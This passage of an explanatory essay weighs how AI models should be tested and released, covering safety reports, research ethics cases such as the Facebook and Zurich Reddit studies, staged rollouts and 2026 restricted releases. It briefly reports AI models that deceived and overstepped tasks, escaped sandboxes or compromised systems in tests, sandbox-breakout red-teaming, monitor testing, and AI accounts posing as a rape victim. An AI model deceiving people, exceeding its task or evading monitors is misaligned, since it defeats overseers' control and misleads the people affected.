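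The signatories asked Google to define deployment as public access, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers for each model and say when they tested it. One signatory, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison fits skipped tests better than late publication of results, but late publication is the better-documented complaint about Google.

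Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. It told TIME that it had also shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it gave the institute access to the model only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's work can't have informed the decision to release it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a statement in which Google defended its testing and reporting but didn't take up the request to define deployment.

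The letter was a little unfair to Google, since it mentions only a "minimal" card and leaves out the much fuller version of 28 April. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", which is also a label that a developer applies to its own work.

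### What developers publish in 2026

By 2026, the leading developers usually published safety documents when they released a model. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 19 February 2026, and Google DeepMind lists a model card with the same date. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a system card. Prompt publication gave both sides a document to argue about in the dispute that followed, but did not settle it. A watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for models that can also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

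The documents have also grown. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, runs to more than 90 pages and has sections on independent testing and on the risk of losing control of a model. On 28 October, Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected cybersecurity defenders, and planned a wider release after collecting feedback and improving the model's guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It opened Carbon to consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). This release was much closer to the "limited" one Doshi had described than Gemini 2.5 Pro's was.

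The law is one likely reason for the change. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful models. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the largest of them must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), fines can reach $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size.

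Publishing on time doesn't make the tests good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. Mowshowitz complained that Google still didn't name the outside testers of Gemini 3, which makes it hard for anyone to confirm what they found.

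### Harmless demos

The main objection to a single standard is that no single level of testing suits every release. If regulators set the standard for Gemini 4, a student releasing a limerick bot would have to produce something like Google's 90-page report, and would probably give up. If they set it at what the student can manage, Google would have to do almost nothing. A standard between the two would still require too much of the student and too little of Google.

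Defenders of a single standard can reply that every developer should answer the same questions, with the amount of work depending on the risk. Before any public release, a developer would have to say what harm the system could do and to whom, what tests it had run and with what results, and how it would withdraw the system if something went wrong. The student could answer on one page after an afternoon of trying to make the bot misbehave, while Google might need experts to spend weeks on the question about weapons alone.

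Google already bases its testing partly on what a model can do. It ran fewer tests for dangerous capabilities on the May 2025 preview because that model differed little from the one before. In the same month, it took extra time over safety evaluations for Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode, because, as it explained in *Gemini 2.5*, it was "defining the frontier". California's law takes a similar approach. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required developers to explain what they do but set no particular standards for their safety plans. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have fuller duties, according to a later analysis.

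This reply has a weakness, because a developer that can choose its own label can also choose its own estimate of the risk. OpenAI relied on such an estimate when it did not report on GPT-4.1. But other people can check an estimate. OpenAI argued that its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and Kahn and Nolan could answer that the company was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks. Nobody can refute the label "experimental" in this way, because almost any release can be called an experiment. Others can check developers' answers only if they are published, so a standard with the same questions for every release must require prompt publication as well as testing.

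If the work required varies with the risk, this position comes close to matching tests to how many people a system reaches. The remaining difference is that developers would have to answer the questions before releasing even the smallest demo.

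## The case for stricter rules when the public is part of an experiment

Under a single standard, calling a release an experiment would not change a developer's duties. Some critics think it should add to them, though developers usually want it to reduce them. A university researcher who experiments on people normally needs a written protocol, approval from an independent committee, the informed consent of everyone who takes part, and a rule for when to stop. These critics argue that a company should take on the same duties if it calls its chatbot research and treats the public's conversations as data. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, argues more broadly that new technologies can affect people at least as much as medical treatments, so anyone who wants strict controls on medical experiments should also want them for experiments with technology.

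### The Belmont principles and the Common Rule

In the United States, a researcher's duties go back to the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. One of the abuses the commission had in mind was the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men to see how the disease progressed. *Read the Belmont Report*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) copy of the text, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people choose whether to take part, and protecting those who can't choose for themselves. Beneficence means doing no harm, and making the benefits as large and the risks as small as possible. Justice means not placing the burdens of research on people just because they are easy to reach or manipulate.

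The commission thought that research volunteers may want to know "considerably more" about the risks than patients do, because volunteers don't need the procedure. This is probably the report's best argument for telling users of an experimental chatbot more than a company would tell its customers. Researchers may withhold some information only if the study can't work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are minimal, and they have a plan to inform people afterwards where appropriate. They must always answer direct questions truthfully.

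But the commission also warned that a procedure isn't automatically research just because it is "experimental" in the sense of new or untested. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. BlenderBot 3 fits that definition fairly well, since Meta collected conversations to study and share them. Google's Bard fits it less well, and looks more like an unfinished product. The commission did want radically new procedures to be formally studied early on, and it wanted a review of any activity with an element of research. In a footnote, though, it declined to set policy on "social experimentation" and left it to a successor.

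The Common Rule, a federal regulation, turns these principles into duties. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". People become human subjects when a researcher obtains information by interacting with them and then studies it. Unless the research is exempt, an institutional review board, usually a committee at the researcher's university, has to approve it before it starts.

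BlenderBot 3 would probably have met both definitions, but the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Relias Media's *Special Report*, discussing Facebook, explains that a private company needn't follow the federal rules if it gets no federal research money and isn't seeking approval for a drug or medical device. This leaves most company experiments outside the rule, however many people they involve. Many would fall outside it anyway because they don't seek general knowledge, as when a company compares two versions of a chatbot only to pick the better one. States can cover more research, and Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on people, whoever pays for it.

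Extending the Common Rule to companies might be less of a burden than it sounds, because the rule exempts many low-risk studies, including some harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance. A lab that invited adults to try a limerick bot might need little more than a consent screen and confirmation that the exemption applied.

### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has the strictest version of these rules. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why Steve Jobs could simply launch the iPhone, whose social effects nobody could predict, when a new cancer drug would have needed a decade of trials.

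Before an American company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. It then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. A review board must also approve the trial. Phase 1 usually enrolls between 20 and 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and mainly tests safety and dose. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients and provides the first real evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand. The company normally applies to sell the drug only after Phase 3.

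Several parties can stop a trial. The company can end it, the FDA can order a "clinical hold", and the review board can withdraw its approval. Many large trials also have an independent committee that reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Each participant can leave at any time.

OpenAI's ChatGPT reached a million people within days, hundreds of times as many as a typical Phase 3 drug trial enrolls. Unlike a drug trial, the launch needed no outside approval. Anyone who considers such a release an experiment should find that contrast uncomfortable.

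Still, the comparison with drug trials fails in several places. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, but Google replaced the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks. A ten-year programme would test a system that no longer existed. A drug trial also has a defined outcome, such as survival after five years, whereas people use a chatbot for thousands of unrelated things. Most of a chatbot's mistakes are trivial, while an untested drug can kill a healthy volunteer on the first day. A developer that hosts its own system can also switch it off for everyone in minutes, but a drug can't be withdrawn from people who have already taken it.

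None of these differences explains why a release should grow from a few hundred testers to a million users in one step, or why only the company should be able to stop it. If anything, small steps are easier with software, because a chatbot developer only has to limit the number of accounts, while a drug company has to recruit every patient.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, has tried to work out which parts of medical ethics apply to experimental technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience using it to judge its risks and benefits from that experience. This definition doesn't depend on what the developer calls the technology, so ChatGPT would have been experimental in 2022 even if OpenAI had sold it as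 a finished product.

Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. More forecasting helps only up to a point, so van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, but he attaches conditions to gradual introduction.

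He drew 16 conditions from the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule by sorting their requirements under four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) and rewriting them for technology. He doesn't intend the conditions as a checklist, and a developer may override one for a good enough moral reason.

The first condition is that developers should use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks before they turn to the public. Microsoft's chatbot Tay fails this condition because Microsoft did not have a few hostile testers try it first. The condition becomes harder to meet as methods improve, and OpenAI's replays of old conversations have already made it harder for any developer with similar data.

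Chatbot developers can meet the conditions on monitoring and stopping more easily than most inventors. They can record every conversation on their own servers. But van de Poel wants monitoring to respect privacy, and people tell chatbots private things. Developers can also switch a system off, unless they have published its weights.

Containment means limiting harm as far as reasonably possible. BlenderBot 3's entry rules and delayed retraining are examples, while Tay had almost no containment. Scaling up in small steps limits the damage and makes it easier to learn from each step. Google's two-step release of Gemini 4 Carbon came closer to this than ChatGPT's launch did, though about two weeks between the steps was not long to learn anything.

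He departs furthest from medicine on consent. A patient in a trial mostly bears the risk alone, but a nuclear accident harms a whole region. If every resident had to consent, each would have a veto. The risks of a new technology may also not be known well enough to inform people about them, and it can be hard to say who is running the experiment. He therefore replaces individual consent with four conditions: people should know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body should approve it, and the people affected should have some influence over it and be able to withdraw.

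These objections to individual consent are weaker for a chatbot than for a nuclear plant, because the company is clearly the experimenter and can ask each user for consent on the sign-up page, as Meta did. The EU's AI Act also has consent rules for some tests outside the laboratory. Sign-up consent doesn't cover people who never use the system, such as someone a bot insults in public, so approval by a public body makes more sense for them. But no parliament could vote on every chatbot, and a regulator that had to approve each one would face the problem of the limerick bot again. This condition is the hardest of the 16 to apply.

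Finally, van de Poel wants a fair distribution of risks and benefits, extra protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for harm that can't be undone. In a research preview, the company gains data and publicity, and users get a free tool. But the people who rely on it most may include those who can't afford a doctor or lawyer to check its answers. OpenAI's refusal to give warranties for its beta services goes against the spirit of his compensation condition.

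### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Two well-known experiments show what happens when researchers don't ask for consent. Both tested software on people who were using an online service for their own reasons, though neither was a product release.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feed, the selection of friends' posts that users see, for 689,003 people. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when the feed loaded. The researchers were testing whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts, and they found a very small effect. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative ones.

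Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The study caused an outcry, and according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. In a passage of the paper quoted by Retraction Watch, the three researchers had argued that users accepted Facebook's data policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". That argument is hard to accept, because informed consent under the Belmont principles normally includes knowing a study's purpose, procedures and risks and being able to withdraw, and people can't withdraw from a study they don't know about.

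Statements collected in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) show that the ethics review was muddled. Susan Fiske, the paper's editor, believed that the review board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had approved the study. Cornell said its board had only decided that no review was needed, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock saw only the results. But the paper credited both academics with helping to design the research. Michelle Meyer, a research ethics scholar, agreed that federal policy didn't require Cornell to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*.

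In July, PNAS published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) about the paper but didn't retract it. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* describes this as an admission that participants may not have known about the experiment and had no chance to opt out. Kramer said that Facebook had improved its internal reviews since 2012 and would learn from the reaction.

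The study probably did little harm to any one person. Facebook already filtered the feed every day for commercial reasons and told users little about how. But the researchers wanted to learn whether the change would affect people's moods, and they could not have known beforehand that the effect would be so small. A board might well have approved the study with a few changes, such as leaving out children and telling participants afterwards. The study supports the case for review mainly because nobody independent had considered the possible harm.

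### The Zurich study on Reddit

In the Zurich case, a committee did consider the study beforehand, but the researchers ran it in a worse form than the committee had advised. The experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. According to Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, they used 13 accounts.

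According to their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the AI saw only the post. In the "personalization" condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third condition, the researchers used a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content.

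The team replied to 1,061 posts and analysed 478, excluding those later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The difference between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that profiling people made the replies more persuasive.

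These results need a large qualification because some of the AI's advantage may have come from lying. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An honest human can't invent a life story to suit the argument, and the published rates don't separate the effect of lying from the rest of the AI's advantage. The team had also dropped more than half of the posts it replied to, which could have raised or lowered the rates.

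The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university's account differs. Ho (2025) reported for the *Washington Post* that the committee had reviewed it as one of four studies in a project on reducing political polarisation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't binding. Although the forum banned AI-written comments, the researchers posted them. They also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics.

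The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had a point about disclosure, since people who know they are in a persuasion study may behave differently. But the researchers could have learned at least part of the answer in other ways. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. Even if the AI had to be kept secret, it's hard to see why it had to pose as a rape victim.

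The researchers eventually told the moderators, who made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 after more than a month of exchanges, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell was more concerned about the forum, since members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. Consent from individual posters wouldn't have prevented that harm to the whole community.

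The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that it had yielded "important insights" and that the risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

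It was still unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on it while it ran. Zurich's data protection commissioner didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

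The Zurich case supports stricter rules, but it also shows that they need to be enforceable. The committee gave good advice, and it made almost no difference because the committee couldn't enforce it. A company's ethics board for public experiments would have the same problem unless the board could stop a launch.

### Objections to experiments as such

Some of the anger at these studies may have come from the idea of an experiment rather than from anything the researchers did. Meyer and colleagues made this argument in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to remember the safety steps for a procedure. The director could print the steps on their badges, hang up a poster, or assign patients at random to one method or the other and see which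 works better. People mostly accepted either method when it was used for everyone, but more of them objected to the comparison. This is odd, because each patient in the experiment gets something people consider acceptable, and the hospital learns which method is better.

If people react this way, a public outcry is poor evidence that an experiment was wrong. Rules based on such an outcry could do harm, because they would let a company impose an untested change on everyone but require it to get permission to test that change.

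Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached a different conclusion in *Critical Condition*, a set of six studies about experiments by companies. Participants accepted an experiment when they accepted each policy in it, even if the experiment involved deception or a lack of consent. Those who objected did so because they disliked one of the policies, and they disliked the experiment no more than that policy on its own.

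The three also suggested that averaging could explain Meyer's result. Suppose half of the participants rate the badge 4 out of 5 and the poster 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies then average 3. If everyone gives the experiment the same rating as the option they like less, it averages 2, lower than either policy, even though nobody dislikes experiments as such.

Meyer and several of her co-authors answered this in a 2020 paper led by Patrick Heck by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. Many approved of each policy but still objected to the experiment. So the aversion seems real for some people and in some situations, but it doesn't explain every objection.

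It explains very little of the Zurich case. Hardly anyone would accept a policy of filling a debate forum with bots that pretend to be rape survivors, so people had good reason to object to an experiment that did so. Facebook's study is closer to Meyer's scenario because users already put up with a filtered feed. Still, many might have objected to a permanent policy of hiding their friends' happier posts.

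For AI releases, Meyer's argument works best when a developer compares two versions of a chatbot that have both passed its usual tests. Requiring a protocol and a review board for that comparison would discourage the developer from checking which version is safer, but the developer could still switch everyone to the new version without checking. The argument doesn't apply to most experimental releases, which expose people to one new system that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. Bard is an example, because Google's own staff had raised warnings about it.

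Stricter rules for anything called an experiment would also be easy to avoid. A company could call the same system a product and publish nothing about what it learned. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist, had a similar worry after the Facebook study, telling Relias Media that criticism might "drive research underground". Van de Poel's definition would be harder to get around because it depends on how much experience there is of people using a system, not on what the company calls it. Under a rule based on that definition, a new kind of system would need outside review and a gradual release, and these requirements would ease as evidence about its use built up.

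## The case for matching tests to the number of people reached

People who want to match tests to reach agree with van de Poel that a new system should spread gradually. They would also require more testing before larger releases. A developer could open a system to the public after light testing if the release is small, contained and reversible. A release is small if few people use the system, contained if the system can't do much to anyone else, and reversible if the developer can stop most of the damage by switching the system off. A chatbot that talks privately with its users is contained in this sense, unlike a bot that posts on Twitter.

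Before each widening of access, the developer must show that the last step went well and run whatever further tests the larger audience requires. If it can't, the release stays the size it is. In an ordinary gradual launch, by contrast, a company adds users on a schedule unless something goes visibly wrong.

This position deals fairly well with the limerick bot. The student could open it to a few hundred people after an afternoon of testing, and would need to do more testing only if the bot became popular. The student would have to cap the number of accounts, though, because the bot could become popular overnight, before the extra tests could be finished.

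### A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses

Suppose a developer's tests miss a fault that harms someone once in 10,000 uses. If 1,000 people each use the system 20 times in a trial, that makes 20,000 uses, and the developer should expect about 2 harms. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. If a million people each use it 20 times, the developer should expect about 2,000 harms.

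The trial will therefore probably trigger the fault, at a thousandth of the harm. But this helps only if the developer hears about it. If people report one harm in ten, the chance that the developer hears of any during the trial falls to 18%. Four times out of five the trial would look clean, and a developer that then went straight to a million people would cause most of the harm it had hoped to avoid. Intermediate steps help a lot, as these figures show for the same fault and the same rate of reporting:

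| People | Uses | Expected harms | Chance that the developer hears of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 200 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 2,000 | over 99.9% |

If the developer goes through these steps in order, and stops to fix the fault after any step in which it hears of a harm, the expected total is about 40. If it goes directly from the first step to the last, the expected total is about 1,640. If the developer heard about every harm, these totals would fall to about 5 with the intermediate steps and about 270 without them.

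A large release also harms more people the longer a fault goes undetected. If the million people spread their 20 uses over a month, the fault harms about 67 of them a day. Fixing it within three days limits the total to about 200 harms, compared with 2,000 if the fix takes the whole month. Some harms take longer to appear than any trial lasts. Someone who follows bad advice about a pension may not find out for years, so a two-week trial would end with no complaints.

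The arithmetic counts every harm equally, which is reasonable for minor harms like rude limericks. If the fault empties a bank account, two cases are too many, and the developer shouldn't start even the small trial after light testing. Severe faults can also be much rarer. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses has a 0.2% chance of appearing in the trial, yet a release to a million people should produce about two cases. The developer has to search for such faults deliberately, however small the trial is.

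A developer cannot limit the number of uses after an irreversible release. If it hosts the system itself, it can stop at 20,000 uses by switching the system off. If the 1,000 people download the model instead, they can keep using it and pass on copies, so the developer should test it for the largest audience it might reach.

### The Partnership on AI's guidance

The best-known attempt to write graded rules for releases is *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which is voluntary. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, published it in October 2023 after consulting people from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, according to its press release. On the guidance's website, a developer picks one of three types of model, from narrow to frontier, and one of four types of release, and the site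 lists minimum practices and additional recommended practices for that combination.

Three of the release types are open access to the weights, restricted access through a hosted service, and closed development inside an organisation. The fourth is "research release", which covers models released "in a restricted manner" to demonstrate concepts, techniques or demos that others can build on. This category excludes small individual projects, so the limerick bot might fall outside the guidance altogether. According to the site, any one of three signs is enough to identify a research release: it showcases research, it would need a lot more work for commercial use, or its model is less capable and robust than commercial equivalents.

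These signs are better than a label that a developer can attach to anything, because they describe the system itself, but they are still loose. Almost any unfinished system is less robust than a finished one, so ChatGPT could perhaps have qualified in 2022 on that ground alone. The words "in a restricted manner" should have ruled it out, since anyone could sign up.

The site classifies releases by what the model can do and how people get access to it, not by how many people will use it. The number of users matters only indirectly, because a developer planning a phased rollout is supposed to select its current stage and return to the guidance as its plans progress. A model that can carry out actions in the real world may count as a frontier model however few people use it. Even narrow models such as music generators have minimum practices, including internal tests for harmful outputs and foreseeable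 unintended uses.

For frontier models with open weights, the guidance recommends developers begin with "staged rollouts and restricted access". The blogger Tim Boucher tried the combination of a frontier model and open weights on the site, and read the answer as more or less "don't do that".

In the original 2023 document, the Partnership invited comments until January 2024 and planned an updated version for later that year. In April 2024 it told the US government, in *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models*, that safeguards for both open and closed models should be "proportionate to risk". In November it issued three checklists. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) is for frontier models that stay closed, and the others are for frontier models with restricted access and for general-purpose models with open access. None is specifically for research releases. The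 open-access checklist lists research as one of a developer's possible purposes, alongside selling a product, so a university that publishes weights gets the same checklist as a company. That seems right for weights, because a person who downloads a model can do the same things with it whoever made it. But the website still offers the research category, so the Partnership's guidance is inconsistent about whether research should have its own rules.

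### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had tried a staged release well before this guidance existed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version once it was published, so the stages limited which versions people could get but not how many people could get them.

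Between the steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave larger versions to outside researchers under agreements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so most of the gain came before the last step. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone. In November it reported seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

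That last finding was reassuring but limited, because spammers don't disclose which model they use and the detector would miss some of their text. The delay also mattered less than OpenAI had planned, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

Still, OpenAI could have acted on some of what it learned from the stages. If the Cornell ratings had jumped between versions, or if people had posted large amounts of text from the August model online, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model, though it couldn't have taken back the versions it had already published.

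### ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI's 2022 release of its image generator DALL·E 2 was much closer to the graded position. OpenAI gave a few hundred people access in April and began admitting up to 1,000 more a week in May. In July it started inviting a million people from the waiting list, and in September it dropped the list. OpenAI called the early stage a "research preview".

Two months later, it used the same words for ChatGPT, which had no waiting list. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. If each of them used it 20 times, a fault that occurred once in 10,000 uses would have done harm 200,000 times. ChatGPT was by then one of the most widely used services on the internet, but its label still suggested a trial.

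OpenAI's staff have said that the response surprised them, and there is no reason to doubt it. But a developer that can't predict how many people will use its system has more reason to cap the number, because a cap works even when the forecast is wrong. OpenAI could have set a cap with a waiting list, which it already knew how to run.

There was some justification for launching ChatGPT openly in 2022. At the time it could only write text, so most bad answers reached one person, who could ignore them. OpenAI ran the service itself and could change it for everyone at once. A waiting list would also have slowed the feedback that OpenAI wanted, although the company could have learned that the chatbot made things up with far fewer than a million users.

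### Restricted and withheld models in 2026

By autumn 2026, developers were restricting access to their strongest models much more tightly. At the end of September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said it would gather feedback before making the model widely available, and it voluntarily gave the US government early access. Anthropic had also limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations.

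Google's planned next step was to open Argon to paying customers of its programming service and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, and it gave no date for a general launch (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* covers monitoring after launch and action against accounts that break the rules. Starting with defenders makes sense for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because defenders can fix some of them before attackers get the model. Paying customers are a less obvious second group. They are easier to identify and ban than anonymous users, but a subscription doesn't show that someone is careful.

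OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

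A rule based only on the number of people reached might have let OpenAI offer GPT-6.1 Astra to a thousand subscribers. But a small trial depends on finding out what went wrong, and a model that oversteps its instructions and misleads people about it could hide the faults the trial is meant to find. Some test results should therefore stop a release of any size.

Outsiders had little basis for judging the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but noted that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision there and called for independent oversight. Jackson gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. OpenAI does have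 a board committee that can hold up a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) that the committee had formally requested a delay twice.

In November, OpenAI said it now reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the steps. During research, the company trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out of their sandboxes. Before staff can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests its alignment and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from staff use, and outside parties test the most capable models.

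This is close to the idea that each expansion of access must be justified, because alerts from one group of users help decide whether the next group gets access. Staff use had already proved useful in July, when employees using a long-running model found failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI said the stronger evidence requirements slow its releases. It also listed GPT-6.1 Astra among models it had held back because it needed more time, which sounds less final than its September statement.

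A review can be no better than the evidence it requires. OpenAI wants to work towards "safety cases" for training, which it defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", though it acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. A developer could write a short safety case each time it plans to widen access. The safety case would have to state how many uses the last stage had, what share of harms people were likely to report, and which result would have stopped the release, not just that the developer had gathered feedback.

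### One user or one agent who can harm many

Critics can object that the number of users is the wrong thing to measure. One person with a model that finds security flaws could attack a hospital, and a single agent with internet access can do damage even if it has no users. OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face during an internal test, when no member of the public was using them.

Developers' own rules already allow for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, "irrespective of deployment plans". Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

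Defenders of graded testing can accept all of this and reply that tests should match a system's whole exposure, not just its number of users. A developer would first check for abilities that make even one user dangerous, and only a system that passed could start with a small release and light testing. This is a good answer, but it complicates the position. A regulator can count accounts fairly easily, but capability is a matter of judgment, and the developer usually makes that judgment. The count also needs to include everyone using the underlying model. Otherwise, a company could launch a thousand demos with a thousand users each and call all of them small.

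Baronchelli's research found that tests of single AI agents can't always predict how agents behave together, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. The example above used a fixed harm rate of one in 10,000, but the rate could rise with the number of users if some harms arise when two agents interact, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. A thousand agents can form about 500,000 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion. Most of those pairs will never meet, but a developer still can't predict the harm among a million agents by multiplying the results of a thousand-agent trial by a thousand. It would have to test groups of agents in simulation and check whether the harm rate rises from one stage to the next. Small increases in audience are more useful in this case, because a sudden jump would give no warning of the rise.

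### Unrepresentative first users

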